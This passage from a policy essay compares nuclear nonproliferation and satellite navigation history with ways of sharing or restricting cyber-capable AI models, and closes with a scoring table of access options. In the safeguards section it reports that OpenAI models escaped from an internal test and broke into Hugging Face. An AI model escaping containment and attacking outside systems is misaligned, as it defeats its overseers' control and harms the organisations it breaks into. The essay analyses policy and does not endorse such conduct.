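Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial, and so better able to build bombs, which could explain why the first row seems to support Fuhrmann. After Miller adjusted for these differences, countries with reactors had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Countries with industrial economies had about seven times the odds of those without. In seven of Miller's nine versions of the analysis, countries with reactors were slightly less likely to seek the bomb, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

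Of the countries that sought nuclear weapons after 1954, only Argentina already had a working power reactor, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries had reactors finished or under construction at some point but never pursued nuclear weapons.

The table's percentages call for caution because they imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries with reactors. Even before Miller adjusted for wealth, dropping Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, shrank the estimated effect by about a quarter and left it no longer close to statistical significance. The success rates in the second row are just as sensitive to a single country. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, they become 50% with one and 28.5% without. Miller makes a good case against a large effect, but there are too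 few cases to rule out a moderate one in either direction.

Miller's explanation for the weak link matters more for AI than the exact odds do. Civilian programmes bring foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies, who are likely to notice secret military work. A government caught building a bomb also risks losing the fuel for its power stations. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

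Iraq shows that suppliers can lose sight of a weapons programme when a country works alone. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

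Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, since they measured different things. A country keeps training and designs after the supplier leaves, but a power station needs fuel every year. In AI, downloaded weights are like the training, and remote access is like the fuel because a developer can withdraw it.

### Kemp on centrifuges and motives

Suppliers lose their leverage when the technology becomes easy to make. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) covers the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries. A centrifuge spins uranium gas fast enough to separate out the slightly lighter atoms that a bomb needs. Kemp found that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled parts. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. By Kemp's account, access to technology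 stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

Secret centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, and most countries that developed their own centrifuges did so unnoticed. According to MIT News, Kemp concluded that existing policies would not have stopped past programmes. He therefore suggested returning to institutions that address why states want the bomb, such as security guarantees, rather than what they can buy.

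Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, so most of the others must have decided that they don't want them or that the consequences would be too severe. Supply controls still have some value. Miller credits American pressure with blocking or restricting sales of enrichment and plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, and only Pakistan went on to build a bomb. Delaying a program by ten years can also help, because the government that wanted the weapon may no longer be in power.

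Cyber-capable models went through a similar change much faster. The centrifuge took a decade or more to come within most countries' reach, while K3.1 Pro's weights were public seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anyone who wants such a capability is unlikely to lose interest in so short a time.

None of these studies measures the effect of refusal directly. A country with no nuclear agreement may have asked and been turned down, or may never have wanted a reactor. A proper test would compare countries that applied and succeeded with similar countries that were refused. That would be hard because Fuhrmann also found that suppliers favoured their allies, and an ally under American protection had less reason to want a bomb. The best evidence on refusal still comes from individual cases like Britain's.

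### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American military system that anyone with a receiver can use. Until 2000, the US government blurred the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres and reserved a better one for its own forces and selected allies. This caused some of the same trouble as export-grade encryption. During the 1991 Gulf War, American troops didn't have enough military receivers and used civilian ones, so the Pentagon had to switch the blurring off temporarily. The US Coast Guard also built a network of radio beacons to correct the errors the Pentagon was adding to the civilian signal.

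The European Commission proposed Galileo, a European satellite navigation system, in 1999. President Clinton ended the deliberate blurring of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. European transport ministers still approved funding for Galileo in March 2002, which suggests that a sharper signal was not their main aim.

The Commission argued in its early papers that Europe would soon depend on satellite navigation for aviation, shipping and much else, and that a foreign military controlled the only widely used system. It also wanted European companies to have a share of a growing market. Several governments, including Germany's and Britain's, had doubted that these reasons justified the cost. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object that Galileo's signals could interfere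 with American military ones. Galileo's supporters could then present the project as a question of independence from Washington, which probably helped them.

Galileo fits the earlier inequality about building or relying on access much better than Britain's bomb does. Europe had excellent access to GPS in 2002, but it built its own system because it couldn't be sure of keeping that access and also expected commercial benefits. Galileo's first services began only in December 2016, nearly 18 years after the proposal, so allies' behaviour in the six months after the June order is weak evidence of whether they will eventually build their own AI models.

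China's motives are harder to establish because popular accounts have embellished the story. In one, the United States switched off GPS for a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, in 1993, when American officials wrongly believed that it was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. In another, the Chinese army lost track of missiles that it fired near Taiwan in 1996 because the Americans had disrupted the GPS signal. A retired Chinese officer gave that second account publicly only in 2009. The American government has not confirmed either story.

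Judging by the dates, neither story is likely to be the origin of BeiDou, China's own satellite navigation system. A Chinese engineer, Chen Fangyun, proposed navigation by two satellites in 1983, and the government approved the programme in 1994, two years before the missile firings. The *Yinhe* affair could have influenced the approval, but it came after Chen's proposal. The stories may well explain some of the later enthusiasm, including the decision to expand the regional system into a global one.

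Europe also contributed to that expansion. China joined Galileo in 2003 and promised €200 million, but the Europeans excluded it from the encrypted government service and much of the decision-making. China completed its own global system in 2020. This refusal is better documented than either of the GPS stories, although a country with China's military ambitions would probably not have relied on Galileo for long.

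Some of the duplication was useful. Most new phones now combine signals from several systems, which makes them more accurate and protects their owners if one system fails. Rival AI models could similarly help defenders by each finding flaws that the others miss, but they would also help attackers.

### Counting uranium and counting copies

Inspectors can apply something like bookkeeping to nuclear material. They add what a plant had at the start of a period to what it received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 88 kg, 2 kg is missing, and they can compare that with the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

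Material accounting has limits even for plutonium and uranium. A large plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without the loss exceeding the margin of error. Inspectors also can't measure material in a centrifuge hall they don't know about. But accounting can't detect the theft of model weights at all, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing from the inventory.

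Remote access is easier to check than copies of weights, and in one respect easier than uranium, because a developer can see each request as it arrives. However, IAEA inspectors answer to an organisation with about 180 member states, while American companies own the logs of Mythos and Daybreak. Other governments cannot confirm what those logs contain or who else has read them.

Peaceful and military uses are also easier to tell apart in the nuclear case. Most power reactors run on uranium that contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, while a weapon usually takes about 90%. The distinction is imperfect because the same centrifuges can produce both, and ordinary reactors make some plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. Still, an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 60%, as Iran's was, knows that no ordinary power station needs it. No equivalent measurement could show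 that the report Mythos Preview wrote on OpenBSD was defensive, because that depended only on who received it.

### An offer open to any state

A government that wants peaceful nuclear technology can read in the treaty what it has to do. If it signs and accepts inspection, it gains a recognised claim to trade, even if it is unfriendly to the United States. Exporters can still refuse to sell, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets further conditions without giving its customers a vote. But an Indonesian energy minister is in a far better position than a Jakarta hospital director who wants Mythos. The US government hasn't published its criteria for the American list, so no promise or inspection the director could offer would guarantee the hospital a place.

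The pace of AI development is a serious obstacle to copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's method. The treaty gave its first members up to 180 days to start negotiating an inspection agreement and another 18 months to bring it into force, or about two years in total. Open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed ones in four to seven months. On the treaty's timetable, terms negotiated for one model would take effect three or four models late, so any bargain over AI access would have to cover models that had not yet been built.

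Refusal also puts the supplier at risk in cybersecurity in a way that it doesn't in nuclear trade. American power stations are no less safe because Washington declines to sell Iran a reactor, but flaws in a foreign company's software can hurt American companies too, as they did in the NotPetya attack.

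## Which arrangements would protect more people at the same risk?

A flaw in a foreign supplier's software can hurt American companies, so the US government has its own reasons to help defenders in excluded states. It can do so without giving them a cyber-capable model. A hospital in Jakarta mostly needs someone to find the flaws in its software and someone to fix them, and the model's developer can find them without giving the hospital an account. Sharing warnings and scanning code for defenders without access would protect many more people while adding little risk of a leak. Opening access to thousands of hospitals and utilities would make a leak almost certain, so it is worth doing only if the developer limits what each account can do.

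### Fixes and warnings without the model

Under the most cautious arrangement, the developer keeps the model and shares the flaws it finds. Vendors write patches as they do now. Shortly before releasing a patch for a serious flaw, the vendor tells national incident-response teams which product is affected and what users can do in the meantime, such as switching off a feature. The teams pass this on to the banks and hospitals they look after.

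FIRST, the global association of incident-response teams, already provides a network for this. It has profiled national teams as small as Tonga's and is working with the German government to build trust between countries in West Africa. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) presents the case for making disclosure a coordinated international effort that includes emergency response organisations. Some governments already publish general advice, such as NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), but a bank needs to know which of its products to patch immediately.

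The main benefit of warnings would be showing defenders which flaws to patch first. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST expects about 66,000 published vulnerabilities this year, and that the count is running 46% above its original forecast. FIRST also found that the risk from exploitable flaws had stayed flat, so most of the additional vulnerabilities can probably wait. In the earlier worked example, the excluded bank took three and a half months to install a patch, which left it exposed for two months. A warning that got the bank to install the patch within a month would remove that exposure. Warnings would not help the utility that uses local software, because nobody would have searched that software for flaws.

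A leaked warning exposes one flaw for a few days, much less than a stolen account would. But some national teams work closely with intelligence agencies, and Microsoft has had trouble keeping such notices secret even among security firms. Vendors could send the workaround early and the technical details only with the patch. Excluded states would have little reason to object, though foreigners would still choose which software to examine.

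### Scans for outsiders

A company that makes hospital billing software could send its code to Anthropic, OpenAI or a contractor with an account. The recipient would run the model, check the findings and return a report with suggested fixes. Anthropic already does something similar for open-source projects, whose maintainers get reports without needing access to the model. That work has produced far more reports than patches, so a scanning service should return only confirmed flaws and, if possible, a tested fix for each.

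In the worked example, a scan that delivered confirmed flaws within two months would cut the utility's exposure from twelve months to five, the same reduction as having the model in April.

The model would be no more likely to leak, but an attacker could submit someone else's code and learn its flaws. The operator would therefore have to send findings about a product only to its maker. Before testing a live system, it would also have to require the owner to prove control of it, perhaps by placing an agreed file on the server.

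Persuading an excluded state to take part would be harder. A scan of its power grid would leave an American company holding a list of the grid's unpatched flaws, so a government that worries about the NSA could refuse a scan for the same reason it might refuse an account. The differential access framework of 2025 proposed a testing service of this kind for models too dangerous to share. It warned that users might fear intelligence agencies would turn the findings into weapons, and that a developer might charge more than the neediest users could afford.

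An operator in a neutral country would help somewhat, but it would still send requests to an American model. A state could also submit the code of ordinary products and withhold its network plans. If it refused even that, it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would be a few months behind the most capable ones. *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a paper from Aspen Digital, the technology programme of an American think tank, stresses the harness, the software that connects a model to files, tools and a memory of earlier work. The researcher Niels Provos used one to replicate some of Mythos's findings with ordinary Claude models. Developers could therefore give a suspicious government a good harness and some training without seeing its code.

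### The framework's other schemes

The framework sketches three more schemes, all of which give people access to a model. One is a rapid-response force, a small coalition of leading defenders such as Apple and CrowdStrike, perhaps joined by governments and groups like the Linux Foundation. It resembles Glasswing but puts more weight on finding flaws before software ships. That would help excluded states considerably, because they buy the same products, and a flaw fixed before release needs no patch for attackers to learn from. Members might need protection from antitrust law to cooperate, and the framework warns against letting that protection favour dominant companies.

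A second scheme would serve independent researchers. The model would refuse to write exploits for most people, but vetted researchers could get them through a separate login. Tens of thousands of skilled people might qualify, so the scheme would be good at reaching neglected open-source code but hard to supervise. OpenAI's Daybreak is fairly close to this scheme, although individuals can't get its most permissive models.

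In the third arrangement, many start-ups and established vendors get early access to build security tools for power companies and other infrastructure operators. Governments provide places to test the tools and help the operators adopt them. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also suggests that governments supply standard data and methods for evaluating cyber-capable models. This arrangement would suit utilities with two IT staff, who could use a finished product but not a raw model.

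None of these schemes depends on nationality, but an excluded state would still judge them by who got in. If the first fifty members were all American again, that state would have little reason to care how the rules were worded.

### Access by function

A developer could instead publish a rule that any hospital, water company or maker of their software qualifies for access if it meets set security standards, whatever country it is in. The US licence exception for cybersecurity tools already works partly this way, since it covers banks and hospitals even in China.

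A published rule for who gets access would help protect software that the AI companies have overlooked. A separate Aspen Digital article argues that no single company can see all the technology that infrastructure depends on, so ad hoc access may leave out whole sectors. *Middle powers in the age of Anthropic's Mythos* (Stephens, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese security company Devcore worried less about Windows than about routers, printers, medical devices and financial terminals. Under a published rule, the makers of those devices could apply for access without waiting for an AI company to think of them.

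Many hospitals would gain little from an account. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a small defender may not be able to make practical use of a model that is formally open to it. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) also treats access and institutional capacity as linked. FIRST expects AI to do the most harm to organisations that can't afford basic security, including underfunded critical services. These organisations would benefit more from having their systems scanned, or from a security firm that uses the model for them.

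Someone could also fake the function test. A criminal group might register a clinic that treats nobody, but checking for a health ministry licence and sending an auditor would probably expose it. An intelligence agency could buy a real clinic, or order an honest one to share its password, and no paperwork would reveal that. The added risk is limited, though, because agencies able to do this can often already build or download a good model.

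The number of members is a bigger problem. If 2,000 hospitals and utilities each had the 0.2% annual chance of a leak estimated earlier from Microsoft's programme, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 98%. The developer should therefore assume that someone will steal an account, and make every account less useful to a thief. It could limit a hospital's account to searching code and systems that the hospital has shown it controls, and block attacks on live addresses. The hospital would still find most of the flaws it needs to fix.

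### A bargain with states

Governments could also qualify by making promises, as they do under the nuclear treaty. A state would promise that its agencies would not use the model for attacks and would report any flaw they found using it to the product's maker within, say, seven days. In return, the state's response team and infrastructure operators would get access, and the US government would promise to give them notice and reasons before ending that access.

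A developer could check the disclosure promise by comparing the day its logs show the model found a flaw with the day the product's maker received the report. If the model found ten flaws in a foreign router and the manufacturer heard about six, the state would have to explain the other four. The comparison wouldn't cover flaws that the state found with its own model, and nobody could prove that an agency had forgotten the details of a flaw after reporting it. Both sides would also have to accept the audit, which probably means using inspectors who don't work for the American government.

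The United States might not accept these terms itself. Its equities process lets the NSA keep some flaws secret, so a rule requiring disclosure of every flaw would bind the NSA as well as foreign agencies. China's 48-hour rule is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because it lets companies report a flaw to the product's maker, though Chinese officials would also learn of it.

States could negotiate such terms at the United Nations, whose permanent body on international cybersecurity was due to hold its first official meeting in July, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026). That would be slow, and it might be quicker for twenty or thirty middle powers to adopt the same rules and approach the developers together, in line with Chatham House's view that they are stronger as a group. The G7's "trusted partners" idea is the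 closest to this that governments have discussed, but its conditions were never made clear.

This arrangement would do the most to discourage states from building their own models. In the earlier example, an ally that put its chance of keeping access at 60% would build its own model. If a bargain raised that estimate to 80%, relying on access would be worth €8 billion and building would be worth €7 billion, so the ally wouldn't build.

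### Fixed end dates

Developers could set a date for widening access whenever they restrict a model. Security researchers have long given vendors a deadline before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic's disclosure policy includes one. For example, a developer could announce that a new model will go first to software makers, then to infrastructure operators everywhere after two months, and to all verified defenders after four.

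Open-weight models follow within about four to seven months, so setting a date for wider access much later than that would achieve little. If the utility with local software waited four months for access instead of seven, its exposure would fall from twelve months to nine, provided that attackers still had to wait until month seven. If wider access also let attackers in, the utility would still be exposed for a year, starting earlier. Access should therefore widen on the set dates, but only to users who have been checked.

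A known date would also help excluded states, which could hire people and prepare their code. But the important patches may not be ready by then. An emergency extension seems unavoidable, and the developer or government should have to give a public reason for it, since otherwise they could postpone the date whenever they liked.

### General release with safeguards

Anthropic tried the most open arrangement in June with Fable 5, which was on sale for three days before the US order stopped it.

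On 14 June, 54 security chiefs, practitioners and vendors published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). The signatories included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and the head of the security company Sophos. Their number soon passed 100, according to SC Media.

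The signatories argued that any tool that helps programmers write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. They also wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese Kimi 2.7 had equivalent capabilities, so the order took good tools from defenders without stopping attackers. But if those models were equivalent, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. The letter is more convincing about finding flaws, which many models do well, than about building exploits, where Mythos Preview was far ahead of older models. The signatories were also defending a model with safeguards, so their letter only weakly supports releasing one without them.

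Safeguards can hinder defenders too. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Fable 5 drew criticism for passing security questions to weaker models. A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. Aspen Digital reports that Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the investigators had to run the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A company that had already passed a developer's checks might have avoided this, which is a good reason to verify defenders before they need help.

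### The debate between wide and narrow release

In its April action plan, OpenAI argued that criminals can do serious harm with moderately capable models and that better ones will almost certainly spread worldwide. It wanted to use the American lead to equip defenders at every level, including local governments. Users of the most permissive models would face the strictest checks, and OpenAI could later cut their quota, make them log in again or withdraw access. This is a strong case for admitting more people, though OpenAI had a commercial interest in making it. The plan offered foreign access only to democratic allies and partners.

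The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, arguing for giving these tools to as many defenders as possible even if some attackers get them too. It also warns that AI companies preparing to sell shares might stop subsidising defenders, and wants the government to pay instead. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly asks Congress to fund vulnerable sectors. For many defenders, funding would matter as much as permission, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to an estimate in IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

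One argument for limiting access to a small group is that each added recipient raises the chance of a leak. Another is that too few people can check the flaws that recipients report. Fifty large vendors can already repair software that billions of people use. Adding a thousand more recipients might mostly produce duplicate reports for the same overworked volunteers.

There is now some evidence that giving access to a small group helped its members. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared large American Glasswing members with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's rules exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, the members more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

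The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by more than half because disclosures more than doubled while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing the extra flaws didn't help attackers, but much weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the patches.

Companies outside the group benefited by accident. After the launch, independent researchers who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They evidently moved to code that Mythos hadn't already scanned. Giving these researchers better tools would probably help the neglected suppliers that are left out when access is limited to a small group.

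Nobody has tested giving Mythos to a very wide group, so the study can't show that a small group is better than a large one. A small group isn't safe either. IAPS warns that it becomes a valuable target. FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, predicted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* that such a model would eventually leak, as secrets shared within trusted groups have before.

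*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests verified access with monitoring as a middle course between a closed circle and open release. That seems right, and access is probably best divided by task. Finding flaws in one's own code helps defenders a great deal, and many models can already do it, so developers should offer it widely. Building exploits for live targets helps attackers more, and fewer defenders need it, so it makes sense to limit that capability to a small circle for the first few months.

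### Scoring the options

The scores below are rough judgements from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. A high score for leak risk means the arrangement adds little danger, and a high score for incentive to build means states have less reason to make their own models. Protection counts people in every country. Verifiability is how easily each side can check that the other is keeping to the terms. Warnings and scans can run alongside any of the other options, so they are more attractive than their separate scores imply.

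| Option | Protection | Leak risk | Verifiability | Incentive to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow circle or rapid-response force | 2: repairs shared products but misses local software | 3: few accounts, but outsiders reached Mythos on its first day | 2: outsiders can't see how members use the model | 1: excluded states have no way in |
| Fixes and warnings | 3: speeds up patching but misses local software | 4: a leak exposes single flaws, not the model | 4: anyone can compare the dates of warnings and patches | 2: foreigners still choose what to examine |
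| Scans for outsiders | 4: reaches local software if its owner agrees | 4: no new accounts, but the results are worth stealing | 2: owners can't tell who else reads the results | 3: gives most of the benefit, but wary states will refuse |
| Researchers and infrastructure vendors | 4: reaches neglected code and small utilities | 2: tens of thousands of users, some with exploit tools | 3: logs show use, but the users are scattered | 2: promises governments nothing |
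| Access by function | 4: covers hospitals and utilities anywhere, though small ones need help | 2: a leak is almost certain, and agencies can fake the test | 4: applicants can read the rule, and auditors can visit | 3: helps a state's hospitals but not its ministries |
| Conditional bargain | 3: could cover whole countries, but only after long talks | 2: governments have strong reasons to cheat | 3: logs expose late reports, but not flaws found elsewhere | 4: any state can qualify, though Washington could still break its word |
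| Fixed end dates | 3: shortens the wait but repairs nothing directly | 3: more users join, but after the first repairs | 5: everyone can see whether the date has passed | 3: states know how long they must wait |
| General release with safeguards | 4: everyone gets some help at once, with gaps in emergencies | 2: attackers can try to beat the safeguards from the first day | 4: any customer can test the safeguards | 3: treats states equally until an order stops it |
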